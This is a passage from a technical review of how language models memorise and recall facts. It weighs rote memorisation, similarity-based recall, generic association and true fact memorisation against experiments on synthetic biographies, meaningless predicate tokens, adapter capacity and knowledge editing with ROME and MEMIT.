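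Neither of these shortcuts can be ignored, because their importance varies between models. In *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022) estimated how much more likely models are to predict an object because it often appears in the pretraining text with the same wording or the same subject. For BERT-base, the estimated effect was about 12 percentage points for wording and 19 for subject. For a RoBERTa-base model that they trained themselves, it was about 17 points for wording and 6 for subject. These estimates assume that no unmeasured factor influenced both the text statistics and the predictions.

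### Similarity-based recall

Similarity-based recall is harder to rule out because it can closely resemble fact memorisation. It returns the object of the closest trained sentence, if that sentence is close enough. If "close" meant "has the same subject and predicate", similarity-based recall would give the same answer as fact memorisation to every query, and no behavioural test could separate the two. They can give different answers only if closeness depends on the wording.

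A test therefore has to vary wording and meaning independently. A count of shared words measures wording largely separately from meaning, unlike the vector distances that Heinzerling and Inui used. The table shows the four combinations for a model trained on "Albert Einstein was born in Ulm", and the answer each hypothesis predicts. These predictions apply if, as before, the model knew nothing about Einstein before this training and Ulm is the town most strongly linked to his name.

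| Query | Wording | Meaning | Similarity-based recall | Generic association | Fact memorisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albert Einstein was born in the city of ___ | Close | Same | Ulm | Ulm | Ulm |
| Albert Einstein was married in ___ | Close | Different | Ulm | Ulm | No recall |
| The place where Albert Einstein first saw the light of day is ___ | Distant | Same | No recall | Ulm | Ulm |
| The wedding of Albert Einstein took place in ___ | Distant | Different | No recall | Ulm | No recall |

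The second and third queries matter most. A model that relies on similar wording gives Ulm for the wedding and misses the birthplace, and a model that has stored the fact does the opposite. In a real experiment, researchers would compare how often the model gives the birthplace in each of the four rows. If it has memorised the fact, it should do so much more often in the rows with the same meaning than in those with a different one, however many words they share with the training sentence.

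"No recall" is hard to test, because the model will still name some town, and people do sometimes marry where they were born. It would help to also train the model on a wedding town, in a sentence that looks quite unlike the birth sentence, such as "The wedding of S took place in O". Fact memorisation then predicts that the model will complete "S was married in ___" with the wedding town, while similarity-based recall still predicts the birthplace.

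Elazar and colleagues have already written 194 queries of the kind that the second row needs, covering 35 predicates. They call these queries anti-patterns. Each keeps the type of the answer but changes the meaning, as when "X works in the field of Y" becomes "X invented the field of Y". In one of their examples, a model completed "Safari is a product of ___" with "Apple" but "Safari was sold to ___" with "Boeing". The second answer is wrong, but the model did not repeat "Apple" just because the prompt contained "Safari". Some anti-patterns only insert "not", and negation causes its own difficulties.

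A model that recalls by similarity could pass the test if its vectors for "born" and "married" are far apart, even though the sentences share every other word. It would pass because its measure of similarity distinguishes the two predicates, which is part of the abstraction that fact memorisation requires. The third row tests the other part, which is recognising the same predicate in very different words.

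### A few examples of the new wording

The 2020 experiment left open whether a few examples taught RoBERTa the meaning of a new wording or only a code for the old one. To find out, researchers can make two copies of the trained model and teach both the same new wording, pairing it with the right predicate in one copy and a wrong one in the other. The first copy learns that "Albert Einstein's birthplace is" continues with "Ulm", and the second that it continues with "Princeton". The researchers then test both copies with queries in this wording about people who were not in the examples, and count how many examples each copy needs to answer, say, 90 percent of them correctly according to the predicate it was taught.

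If the model uses the meaning of "birthplace", the second copy should need more examples, because its examples contradict what the word means. If the model treats the wording only as a code, both copies should need about the same number. Researchers should also run the comparison with a wording about death, in case the model finds birthplaces easier to retrieve.

Results from Wu and colleagues make this comparison necessary. Their model first memorised pairs of subject and object joined by an artificial token that stood in for the predicate. For books and their authors, eight passes over a single example in real words were enough for the model to answer 76 percent of queries in other wordings. This alone does not show that the model had quickly gained access to the right meaning, because wrong predicates spread as well. After the model had memorised 100 pairs of the form "A is the mother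 of B", Wu and colleagues fine-tuned it on 50 of them with sentences such as "A is abusing B". The model then applied "is abusing" to the other 50 pairs too, while still answering correctly about mothers. A predicate can therefore transfer to people outside the examples even if the model never stored it for anyone. The two experiments used different predicates and different numbers of examples, so comparing them does not show how much the right meaning helps.

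Wu and colleagues included a control with unrelated prompts, which consisted of the subject's name followed by small talk, such as remarks about the weather. Before the examples of real wording, the model produced the memorised object in response to 3 percent of these prompts, and afterwards to 26 percent. For questions in untrained wordings, the scores were 38 and 75 percent. The probability of the object after small talk stayed near zero throughout, so how serious the leak looks depends on the measure. However, small talk does not ask for anything, so a model could ignore it and still be unable to tell a question about someone's mother from one about their teacher.

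Examples can also help by showing what kind of answer is wanted. When Cao and colleagues put ten solved examples in front of each question, BERT's accuracy rose from 30 to 36 percent. They then ranked the right answer only against others of the same type, such as other cities. Its rank improved for 33 percent of the questions and worsened for 31 percent, about what chance would produce. The examples had taught BERT what type of answer to give without helping it choose the right one within that type. Pairing birthplaces with places of death avoids this difficulty because both answers are places.

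Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021) raised a similar worry in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]* about prompts optimised on example facts. Such prompts retrieve more facts than handwritten ones, but some of the answers may come from the examples, so they ran control experiments to separate "learning" from "learning to recall". In a fine-tuning experiment, people who appeared in neither the original training nor the examples can serve as a similar control. If the model's score on these people rises after it is trained on the examples, it has learned to guess better, and better guessing probably accounts for part of the rise for everyone else.

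### Using the wrong answers

Most studies report only the model's accuracy. If the model is trained on two facts about each person, and the objects of both facts are of the same kind, its wrong answers can also show how often it ignored the predicate. Suppose researchers ask the model for each person's birthplace and place of death in matching new wordings. Let *c*₁ be the share of birth queries that the model answers with the right object, and *k*₁ the share that it answers with the control object, which is the place of death. Let *c*₂ and *k*₂ be the same shares for death queries, where the control object is the birthplace.

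Now suppose that each person falls into one of four groups. For a share *P*, the model uses the predicate and gets both towns right. For a share *B*, it gives the birthplace whichever town the query asks for, and for a share *D* it always gives the place of death. For everyone else, rote memory fails on the new wording and the model gives neither town. Then:

- *c*₁ = *P* + *B* and *k*₁ = *D*;
- *c*₂ = *P* + *D* and *k*₂ = *B*.

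The generic share, *B* + *D*, equals *k*₁ + *k*₂. The predicate-sensitive share, *P*, equals both *c*₁ − *k*₂ and *c*₂ − *k*₁. The table shows the calculation for two invented cases.

| | *c*₁ | *k*₁ | *c*₂ | *k*₂ | Generic | Predicate-sensitive | Neither town |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First invented case | 45% | 5% | 35% | 15% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Second invented case | 45% | 20% | 25% | 40% | 60% | 5% | 35% |

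Both models get 45 percent of the birthplaces right. The first uses the predicate for 30 percent of people, and the second for only 5 percent. The correct answers alone show only that this share is between 0 and 35 percent for the first model and between 0 and 25 percent for the second. The wrong answers narrow each range to a single figure. Specificity scores in knowledge editing depend on a similar count of how often an edit target appears in answers that the edit should have left unchanged.

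The calculation assumes that both predicates behave alike. If the model can interpret the new wording for births but not for deaths, some people will contribute only to *c*₁, and *c*₁ − *k*₂ will be larger than *c*₂ − *k*₁. A clear difference between these two estimates therefore suggests that the groups do not describe the model well. Agreement is weaker evidence that they do, since errors can cancel out. Predicates can differ, as Elazar and colleagues found when they measured the pull of the object most often seen with a subject. Averaged over 25 versions of BERT, it was about 2 percentage points for place of birth but 58 for "capital of". With few people, the estimates may also disagree by chance. In a sample of 100, a share of 45 percent has a standard error of about 5 points.

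The calculation also assumes that rote recall produces neither town, but recall based on similar wording can produce one. If both new wordings look more like "S was born in O" than "S died in O", the model will return the birthplace each time, and the calculation will count that as generic association. If each wording resembles its own training sentence, the calculation will count the same kind of recall as predicate-sensitive. The predicate-sensitive share therefore does not yet measure fact memorisation, and researchers still need queries that separate wording from meaning.

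Lucky guesses raise all four numbers. A model that always answers "London" will be right about everyone born there, and will seem to give the control object for everyone who died there. Assigning equally common towns at random keeps this effect small, and testing the model on people left out of training can provide an estimate of it.

The model may also swap the towns, giving the place of death for the birth query and the birthplace for the death query. A distracting word such as "died" might cause this. Each percentage point of swapped answers raises the calculated generic share by two points and lowers the predicate-sensitive share by one, even though a model that swaps the towns consistently is responding to the predicate.

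Tabulating both answers for each person reveals the swaps, but the number of people with two correct answers can overstate the predicate-sensitive share. A model that links a name to two towns and picks one at random each time will get both answers right for a quarter of people and swap them for another quarter. Subtracting the swaps from the correct pairs, as the calculation in effect does, correctly gives zero for this model, but it gives the wrong share for a model that consistently misreads the query. Asking about each person in several matched wordings would help distinguish the two, because random choices should vary between wordings and a consistent misreading should recur.

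## Rote memorisation: recall tied to the wording

Heinzerling and Inui defined rote memorisation as storing facts with little or no abstraction, so that even a small change to the query prevents recall. Behavioural experiments observe only the failed recall. But a model can store a fact quite well and still fail to recall it because it never learned that a particular question asks for that fact. Several later studies trained models to recite facts almost perfectly, then tried to get them to recall the same facts with different wording. These studies reached very different conclusions about how hard this is.

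### A version of the hypothesis worth testing

The 2020 experiment refuted the strictest version of rote memorisation, in which any change to the string prevents recall. In the loosest version, accuracy merely falls as the wording moves away from the trained sentence. This is true of almost every model tested, and it is hard to distinguish from similarity-based recall.

A more useful version of the rote memorisation hypothesis is that the model stores each statement separately. If so, training it on a new wording for half of the people should not help it answer queries in that wording about the other half. If the model instead uses a shared predicate, it should be able to answer them for everyone. This test works even for a model that initially fails every reworded query.

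If recall doesn't spread from one wording of a fact to another, that is good evidence that the model stores the two wordings separately. By this standard, RoBERTa memorised by rote only when it had not been pretrained, and most clearly for the least similar wordings. Recall that does spread doesn't establish fact memorisation on its own, because the model may have learned the new wording only as a code for the old one.

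### Biographies that models could recite but not use

The best-known failure of this kind is reported in *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2023). Allen-Zhu and Li invented 100,000 people and generated a six-sentence biography for each, covering birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and place of work. They trained small models from scratch on the biographies, fine-tuned them on questions about half of the people, and tested them on questions about the other half. The models predicted the first token of each fact in the biographies with more than 99 percent accuracy and learned the answers used in fine-tuning, but they averaged 9.7 percent on the test questions. A larger model did no better after 1,350 passes through the biographies.

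More than half of those few correct answers were birth dates, which always came straight after the person's name. This suggests that position mattered, and the results for other versions of the biographies support that.

| Biographies in the training data | Correct answers about the other people |
|---|---|
| One per person, facts in a fixed order | 9.7% |
| One per person, facts in a random order | 4.4% |
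| The same six sentences in five different orders | 70% |
| Five differently worded versions, fixed order | 41% |
| Five differently worded versions, random order | 96.6% |

Reordering the sentences helped more than rewording them, even though it changed almost none of the words. Recall in these models therefore depended less on how a sentence was phrased than on the text before it. To check this, Allen-Zhu and Li trained a simple classifier to predict each fact from the model's internal vectors at different points in a biography. With one biography per person, the classifier could not predict the employer until the words just before the employer's name. With five varied and shuffled biographies, it could predict nearly every fact as soon as the model had processed the person's name.

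In the first case, the model had learned something like "the person born on October 2, 1996 who studied communications at MIT works for Meta". That is enough to recite the biography, but a question that gives only the name contains none of those details. Recall was still a function of the string, *f*(*w*), but *w* included the preceding sentences as well as the one that stated the fact.

When some people had several varied biographies, the models also correctly answered more questions about people who had only one. The varied examples seem to have taught the models to attach facts to names in general.

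These models were trained only on invented biographies. Starting from a pretrained model solves only part of the problem, since the pretrained Llama that Zhang and colleagues used still failed on most questions about the other people when the questions came after the biographies. More repetition doesn't seem to help. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?*, training a pretrained model on one repeated statement for 192 steps instead of 24 did not make it better at applying the fact or combining it with others. Spreading the same 192 steps over 24 different recall and restatement prompts shrank the accuracy gap to 5.4 percentage points.

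None of this shows that the facts were missing from the models. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) reports that models trained identically on the same new facts can retrieve them differently, depending on which forms of request they were trained on beforehand. If that is right, a model's failure to answer a question can reflect that earlier training as much as the way it stored the fact.

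### Reciting a document and learning what it says

*FictionalQA* distinguishes verbatim memorisation of a passage, factual memorisation of its content, and stylistic memorisation, in which the model learns the format and recurring phrases of the training text but not its content. Verbatim memorisation is similar to what the rote hypothesis describes, but a model that can recite a passage may also have learned the facts in it.

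The experiments used invented events, each described in a structured fact sheet and in documents such as news articles and blog posts. Models memorised the fact sheets fastest, but training on them improved answers to questions the least, even though a fact sheet states the facts more plainly than a blog post does. There were far fewer fact sheets than documents, so the models saw each fact sheet more often. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of repetition from the effect of uniform wording.

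In the first few hundred training steps, the models became better at predicting unseen documents. They learned to recite the training documents only later, and by then their predictions of unseen ones were getting worse. When invented text made up half or all of the training data, instead of 5 percent, the models learned to recite without first getting better at predicting unseen documents. So rote memorisation can come last, and is not always a stage on the way to something better.

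The early improvement may not have been factual. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy rose from 31.9 to 45.3 percent on multiple-choice questions about events in the training data, but it also rose from 30.5 to 43.4 percent on questions about events held out entirely. Only about half a percentage point of the improvement was specific to the trained events, so most of it must have come from something the events had in common, such as style or typical content.

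### A meaningless token in place of the predicate

Wu and colleagues set out to show that a model can memorise by rote first and generalise afterwards. Their main experiments used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a pretrained model with 1.5 billion parameters. It learned 100 invented subject-object pairs for each of five predicates, such as author and capital. A new, meaningless token stood between the two names in place of an English predicate, as in "Gene Finley X Cody Ross", where X is the token. Each predicate had its own token, shared by all 100 of its pairs.

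After 20 passes, the model could complete the pairs perfectly. When the researchers asked about them in ordinary English, it produced the right object 36 percent of the time. They then trained it for one pass on 50 of the 100 pairs, using one English prompt per predicate, such as "The author of S is". Its accuracy on the other 50 pairs rose to 76 percent, tested with ten wordings not used in training. Seven other models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, also improved substantially.

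That accuracy score counts an answer as correct if the object appears anywhere in the next 50 tokens. A stricter measure is the probability that the object comes immediately after the prompt. For the held-out pairs, this probability rose from 0.18 to 0.79 with the practised prompt, but only from 0 to 0.17 with new wordings. The table compares these probabilities with two other measures, which are averaged over five repeated runs and so differ slightly from the figures above. In the multiple-choice test, the model had to rank the object above 99 alternatives.

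| Prompt | Probability of the object, before and after English examples | Object appears in generated text | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practised English wording | 0.18 → 0.79 | 52% → 95% | 70% → 90% |
| New English wordings | 0 → 0.17 | 38% → 75% | 35% → 57% |
| Subject's name alone | near 0 → near 0 | 100% → 97% | 38% → 46% |
| Name followed by small talk | near 0 → near 0 | 3% → 26% | 17% → 21% |

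The low probability for new wordings probably understates recall, because most of these prompts were questions such as "Who wrote S?", and a model can reasonably start its reply with "The author of" before naming anybody. The generated text probably overstates recall, because the model can recite the memorised pair somewhere in its reply, whatever the question was. The multiple-choice scores, which avoid both problems, show a real but smaller improvement.

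Wu and colleagues found that the model gave the object near-zero probability right after the name, and took this as evidence that recall depended on the token. But the token directly follows the name in every memorised pair, so a model that has learned the pairs well must predict the token there and give the object almost no probability. When the model was allowed to continue, it produced the object every time, presumably by writing the token first. A better control would put another predicate's token after the name. If the model still produced the same object, the token would not be affecting its recall.

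The small-talk prompts pass when measured by probability but do less well on generated text. Each subject also had only one object in the training data, so the main experiment had no control facts and can't show that the model used the predicate to choose between two objects.

### How little practice was enough

Practice with a single book in one English wording let the model answer roughly three-quarters of newly worded queries about 100 memorised books. One example can't teach a model 99 other facts, so what it had stored about the other books must have been connected in some way.

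At least in this set-up, more thorough memorisation helped the model recall the facts in new wordings after English practice. After three passes through the books, the model could complete only 48 percent of the memorised pairs, and after English practice on half of them it scored 35 percent in new wordings. After six passes it could complete all of them, and the same practice brought its score in new wordings to 89 percent. With ten passes, that score rose to 98 percent.

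Although all the training was in English, training on the new wording also let the model recall the pairs from prompts in German, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese that kept the English names of the subject and object. When the researchers translated the names too, the model could no longer recall the pairs. Recall had become fairly independent of how a prompt worded the predicate, but it still depended on how the names were spelled.

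Wu and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on all 100 pairs directly in English, without memorising them first. With one wording and a similar amount of training text, this model reached 52 percent on new wordings, compared with 76 percent for the two-step method. With ten wordings, it reached 91 percent, while the best two-step result, also with ten, was 95 percent. The token gave a clear advantage when the training text used one wording, but varied wording removed most of that advantage.

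They also tested whether the model could use the memorised pairs for anything beyond rewording. For the "mother" predicate, they trained the model on 50 pairs in the reverse direction. Its accuracy on the other 50 rose from 0 to 26 percent, compared with 1 percent for ordinary fine-tuning. Models trained on "A is B" tend to fail when asked for "B is A", which is known as the reversal curse. This result is a modest exception, but the model had seen examples of reversal.

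In a two-step test, the model learned who was whose mother and where the children were educated, and then had to say where a given woman's child was educated. It generated the right school 36 percent of the time after 20 passes of prior memorisation, compared with 14 percent without any. But its generation accuracy was still 14 percent after 5, 10 and 15 passes, and its multiple-choice score was 16 percent after both 15 and 20. Because the improvement appeared only at 20 passes and only when the model generated the answer, it is weak evidence that memorisation helped the model to reason.

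### Did the token already stand for a predicate?

Wu and colleagues described the process as rote learning followed by generalisation. In their view, the English examples gave meaning to memorised material that had none. But the model may already have learned to treat the token as a predicate, in which case the examples only supplied its English translation. Each token appeared 2,000 times in training, always between the same two kinds of thing, such as a book and a writer. A person who saw an unknown word in that many sentences would conclude that it names some relation between books and writers, without knowing which one.

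The strongest evidence for this second account comes from a version of the experiment without the token. The model memorised each subject followed directly by its object, and was then trained on half of the pairs in English. For the held-out pairs, the object's probability rose only slightly with the English prompt used in training and not at all with new wordings, as expected if the facts are stored separately. The shared token seems to have connected the facts in the original experiment.

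A later test supports the same conclusion. After the model had practised English, the researchers taught it 100 new pairs per predicate using only the old tokens. English prompts retrieved these pairs with high probability too, although the model had never seen any of them in English. The model must have linked the English wording to the token itself, because it had not yet seen the new pairs when it practised English.

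The model's internal vectors are harder to interpret. Wu and colleagues took the vector at the end of each memorised prompt and measured how much more similar vectors were within a predicate than between predicates. The difference rose from 0.058 before training to 0.191 after 20 passes, and to 0.258 after the English examples. The vectors had therefore begun to cluster by predicate before the token at the end of each prompt had any meaning in English. However, all the prompts for one predicate ended in the same token and led to the same kind of object, and either could produce clusters. The measure shows that the model distinguished the predicates, which it could do without having learned what they mean.

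The similarity between the token prompts and English prompts is somewhat more informative. For the practised wording, it was already 0.87 before practice and rose only to 0.90. For new wordings it rose from 0.58 to 0.71, and for small talk it stayed at 0.50. The practised prompts were short, unfinished statements, much like a name followed by the token, whereas most of the new ones were questions. This similarity may explain why the model gave the right object for half of the practised prompts before any practice, a pattern similar to the correlation between distance and accuracy in the 2020 experiment.

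The token most plausibly acted as a predicate with a role but no definite meaning. If so, the model had already stored many facts under a common predicate, which is one of the abstractions that fact memorisation requires, but had not connected that predicate to English. This would not be rote memorisation in the sense of storing each fact separately, even though the training was highly repetitive. This interpretation could be tested by giving each of the 100 pairs its own token. If the effect of English examples for half of the pairs still generalised to the rest, a shared predicate was unnecessary, and there would be a much stronger case that the model first stored the pairs by rote and they acquired meaning later.

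This also helps to explain why Allen-Zhu and Li found it so hard to make memorised facts usable. In their biographies, most facts followed other facts about the same person, and the models used those earlier facts as cues. In the token experiment, the only cues were the name and the token, and any question about the fact supplies the name. The studies also differ in other ways. The Qwen model had already learned English, it had 500 facts to learn instead of 600,000, and its reply counted as correct if it mentioned the object anywhere.

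Rote memorisation and fact memorisation are therefore competing explanations of how a model recalls a particular fact at a particular time. During training, one can replace the other, but this doesn't always happen, and the order isn't fixed. Calling rote memorisation a stage suggests that further training will end it, but the biography models still relied on it after hundreds of passes.

### Rewording fails earlier as the number of facts grows

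Recall may also become more dependent on wording when a model has too much to store. Wang, Xu and Guo (2026), in *The Cost of Compression*, taught a 32-billion-parameter model to associate random names with digits from 0 to 9. They trained only an adapter, a small set of parameters added to the model, which limited its capacity for new facts. Each fact appeared in two templates. They asked for the digits directly, in paraphrases, and in queries that reworded the relation.

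| Facts taught | Direct query | Paraphrase | Reworded relation | Directly recalled facts that survive paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96.5% | 84.8% | 80.6% | 86% |
| 2,048 | 94.8% | 80.4% | 76.2% | 83% |
| 8,192 | 66.6% | 42.9% | 37.4% | 58% |
| 28,672 | 15.4% | 12.2% | 10.9% | Too few to estimate |

The last column corrects for guessing, which gives the right digit 10 percent of the time. If the model recalls a share *r* of the facts and guesses the rest, its accuracy is *a* = *r* + 0.1(1 − *r*), so *r* = (*a* − 0.1)/0.9. With 8,192 facts, *r* is 63 percent for direct queries and 37 percent for paraphrases. If the model can directly recall every fact it recalls from a paraphrase, then it still recalls 58 percent of the directly recalled facts when the query is paraphrased, compared with 86 percent with 512 facts.

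Wang and colleagues explain the overall decline with information theory. Storing one of ten equally likely digits without error takes log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits, so an adapter that can hold *B* bits and has to store *M* facts will make some errors once *B*/*M* falls below 3.3. But this limit doesn't depend on how a query is worded, so it doesn't predict that paraphrases will fail first.

This has at least two possible explanations. When an adapter has many facts to store for its size, it may store more of them in a form tied to the training templates, which would be a shift towards rote memorisation. Or it may store every fact more weakly, so that only the most familiar query is enough to recall it. Comparing adapters of different sizes could help to distinguish these explanations. For a smaller model with 8,192 facts, a larger adapter cut the error on direct queries from 70 to 10.5 percent. If weak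 storage were the only cause, a large adapter with many facts and a small adapter with fewer facts that had the same accuracy on direct queries should also have similar accuracy on paraphrases.

The experiment does not test for generic association, because each name was paired with only one digit, so a model that ignored the predicate could have answered every query correctly.

### Evidence that would favour rote memorisation

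Low accuracy on paraphrases can result from weak storage or an unfamiliar question format, as well as from recall tied to the wording. A stronger test for tied recall would use facts that the model recalls with high probability in their trained wording, which makes weak storage unlikely. The model should also be able to answer the new wording for other facts, which would rule out the format as the cause. If training on that wording for half of the facts then didn't improve accuracy on the rest, separate storage would be the best explanation.

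A classifier that reads the model's vectors could provide internal evidence of rote memorisation. It should recover the object after the full trained text, but not after the subject and predicate in different wording. The single-biography models of Allen-Zhu and Li come closest to meeting all these conditions. They had memorised the text almost perfectly, they could answer questions in the same format about the people used in question training, and the classifier could not recover most facts from the vectors at the person's name. The pairs that Qwen learned without a token are a smaller example in a pretrained model, though without the internal evidence.

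The case would be weaker if a handful of examples enabled the model to recall the remaining facts, as happened for most wordings in the 2020 experiment and for the pairs with a shared token. Researchers would then need to determine whether the examples had enabled the model to use a predicate it had already stored or had only taught it to name the one object it associated with each subject. Most of these later experiments can't distinguish these explanations, because they either taught one fact per subject or asked for facts whose answers were of different kinds.

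## Generic association: recall triggered by the subject

Heinzerling and Inui expected generic association to be most common where a subject appears mostly with one object. How much a model gains from using the predicate depends on how dominant that object is.

### When ignoring the predicate costs nothing

Training makes the right object more probable, so it encourages a model to use the predicate only as far as the predicate improves the prediction. Suppose that a share *q* of the training sentences about Einstein end in "Ulm" and the rest in "Princeton". A model that goes by his name alone can do no better than give "Ulm" a probability of *q*. Its average error per sentence, in bits, is then

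*H*(*q*) = −*q* log₂ *q* − (1 − *q*) log₂(1 − *q*).

A model that also uses the predicate can reduce this error to zero, so learning to use the predicate can lower the error by *H*(*q*). This gain is 1 bit per sentence if the two towns are equally common, 0.47 bits if nine sentences in ten end in "Ulm", 0.08 bits if 99 in 100 do, and zero if they all do.

The model may still respond to the predicate when the gain is zero. A pretrained model already responds differently to "was born in" and "died in", and it may also do so with a new fact.

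Updating a single fact is the extreme case. In knowledge editing, researchers change a model's parameters so that it gives a new object, the edit target, for one chosen fact. If they want the model to name Steve Jobs as the founder of Microsoft, every sentence they train on ends in "Steve Jobs". The model may have learned hundreds of other facts about Microsoft, but unless the editing method includes some of them, training does not penalise the model for answering "Steve Jobs" to questions about those facts too.

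### How ROME changes a fact

Much of the evidence comes from ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022. It relies on a division of labour inside the model. Attention carries information from one token to another, while feed-forward layers process the vector at each token separately. ROME treats a matrix *W* in one feed-forward layer as a memory that turns a key vector *k* into a value vector *Wk*. An edit has three steps:

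1. Compute the key *k*\* at the last token of the subject's name, averaged over several random preceding texts.
2. Search for a value *v*\* that, when it replaces the layer's normal output at that token, makes the model complete "Microsoft was founded by" with "Steve Jobs".
3. Change *W* so that it turns *k*\* into *v*\*, while disturbing other keys as little as possible.

After the edit, the layer's output for any key *k* is

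*Wk* + *a*(*k*)(*v*\* − *Wk*\*), where *a*(*k*) = (*k*\*ᵀ*C*⁻¹*k*) / (*k*\*ᵀ*C*⁻¹*k*\*).

Here *C* summarises the keys that occur in ordinary Wikipedia text. The factor *a*(*k*) is 1 for the edited subject's key and should be close to 0 for unrelated keys.

In a left-to-right model, the vector at "Microsoft" cannot depend on the words that follow. "Microsoft was founded by" and "Microsoft is based in" therefore produce the same key, and the edit alters both in the same way. Words before the name can change the key, but only slightly. Liu, Si and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Covariance Trap*, compared keys for the same fact phrased as a statement, a question and an instruction. The keys had an average cosine similarity of 0.88 to 0.92, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way. The average for two different subjects was about 0.04.

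The part of the model that ROME changes thus responds almost entirely to the subject, like *g*(*s*) in the notation for generic association. The final answer could still depend on the predicate, because later layers combine the altered vector with the rest of the query. In principle, *v*\* could represent "founder: Steve Jobs" and not just "Steve Jobs", but the search in step 2 tests it with only one predicate. The only safeguard is a penalty for changing how the model continues "Microsoft is a".

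### The subject and the predicate as triggers

Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2024) built a benchmark called EVOKE to find out when edited models wrongly answer with the edit target (*Uncovering Overfitting in Large Language Model Editing*). In one example, the edit changes the origin of the musician Spike Hughes from London to Philadelphia. The edited model is then tested on questions to which "Philadelphia" is a wrong answer. One asks for Hughes's profession, which keeps the subject and changes the predicate. Another asks where Max Mosley came from, which keeps the predicate and changes the subject.

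The table gives the mean probability of the edit target in these tests for GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model from 2021, and the newer Llama-2-7B.

| Model and method | Other questions about the edited subject | Same predicate, other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, unedited | 0.63% | 0.31% |
| GPT-J, ROME | 54.15% | 2.51% |
| GPT-J, plain fine-tuning | 37.5% | 56.46% |
| Llama-2-7B, unedited | 0.74% | 1.18% |
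| Llama-2-7B, ROME | 21.82% | 2.09% |
| Llama-2-7B, plain fine-tuning | 9.74% | 23.12% |

The ROME results are close to what generic association predicts. The subject's name makes the target far more probable even when the predicate has changed, while the predicate has little effect without the subject. GPT-J gave the right answer a higher probability than the target for 80 percent of the other questions about the subject before the edit, but for only 7 percent afterwards.

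After plain fine-tuning on the new fact, the predicate was instead the stronger trigger in both models, which makes many of the errors look more like predicate-only guesses. Zhang, Ye and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning links the whole input to the target, whereas ROME works through the subject's vector. The training method affects which part of the query triggers the error, so a model fine-tuned on facts may not fail in the same way as a model edited with ROME.

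The figure of 37.5 percent needs some caution. In the same results, the right answer had a mean probability of only 0.38 percent but was more likely than the target in 61.5 percent of cases. All three figures can be correct only if the target's probability was near zero in those cases and near 100 percent in the rest. That pattern could be real, or the published figures could contain a mistake. In GPT-2 XL, a smaller model, fine-tuning raised the target's probability on these questions only from 0.5 to 2.8 percent.

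The two tests also use different edits. EVOKE's questions about the edited subject come from a separate set of 458 edits, while its other tests use a set of 1,031 (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *REACT*). It is therefore safer to compare methods within one column of the table than to compare columns.

Zhong and colleagues ran EVOKE on two models from 2024, using MEMIT, a successor to ROME that spreads the change over several layers and can make many edits at once. On other questions about the edited subject, the target's mean probability was 60 percent in Llama 3.1 8B and 43 percent in Qwen2.5-7B. For the same predicate with other subjects, it was 5 and 2 percent respectively. They did not include the unedited models. GRACE, a method that leaves the weights unchanged and hardly affects reworded queries, gave about 13 percent on the subject test in both models, so some of the target's probability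 may have been there before the edit. The asymmetry seen with EVOKE in GPT-J nevertheless seems to persist in newer models.

Their fine-tuning results are much more extreme. The target's probability was about 89 percent for other questions about the subject and over 99 percent for other subjects. On a separate benchmark, the fine-tuned models kept only about 1 percent of their answers to questions outside the edit. Fine-tuning had damaged the models so badly that neither the subject nor the predicate can explain the errors, and the result is weak evidence about more careful fine-tuning.

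### Excess attention to the subject

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing*, examined GPT-J's internals to find the cause. They edited 1,683 facts one at a time with ROME and asked about unrelated properties of the edited subjects. On these questions, the model assigned a mean probability of 48.4 percent to the edit target and 3.3 percent to the correct answer. For example, after an edit that moved the Eiffel Tower to New York, a model might give "New York" as the tower's colour.

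To predict the next word, the model gathers information from earlier tokens through many parallel attention heads, each with its own weighting of those tokens. Wang, Tang and colleagues found that after a ROME edit, some heads put far too much weight on the last token of the subject's name, where the edit inserts the new value. Larger changes in the attention weights were associated with a higher probability of the wrong answer, with a correlation of 0.62.

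They then ran the edited model with its attention weights in ten consecutive layers replaced by those of the original model. The probability of the edit target fell by 54 percent in one test and by 90 percent in the other, and the right answer became more probable. This intervention is better evidence than the correlation. The increase for the right answer also makes it unlikely that the replacement cut off all information about the subject, since the model still needed some of that information to answer correctly.

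Excess attention may not be the whole cause. Before editing, GPT-J preferred the right answer to the target on 80 percent of these questions. Editing reduced this to 12 percent, or to 28 percent when the researchers added a penalty for excess attention to the procedure. For Llama 3 8B, the corresponding figures were 93, 29 and 48 percent. Either the penalty removes only part of the excess attention, or something else contributes.

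Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, argue that these edits work because of excess attention. They trained a single mask that sets about 10 percent of the weights in the edited matrix to zero, choosing weights whose removal would undo many different edits. They then applied the mask to edits it had not been trained on. The original object became more probable than the edit target again for 82 percent of these edits in GPT-2 XL and 79 percent in Llama 3.2 3B. The mask could hardly have supplied facts it had never been trained on, so the models must still have had most of the originals. When they kept the mask in place during editing, the success rate of new edits fell from 98 to 38 percent.

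An edited model can therefore store both a fact and a competing association. The association usually determines the model's answer, so the old fact appears lost in tests of those answers. A generic answer does not prove that the model has nothing better stored. The same may be true of fine-tuned models, but Holmov and colleagues tested only ROME and MEMIT.

### Specificity scores that miss the failure

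The usual tests of editing would not have revealed this. They check whether the model gives the target in the edited wording and in paraphrases, and whether it has kept its other knowledge, which is measured by a specificity score. GPT-J edited with ROME passed more than 99 percent of the tests on the edited wording and paraphrases. On the standard specificity test, which uses other subjects with the same predicate, it scored 79 percent, compared with 82 percent before editing. Wang, Tang and colleagues point out that a model can do well on such tests by recognising the subject and giving the object, whatever the relationship between them.

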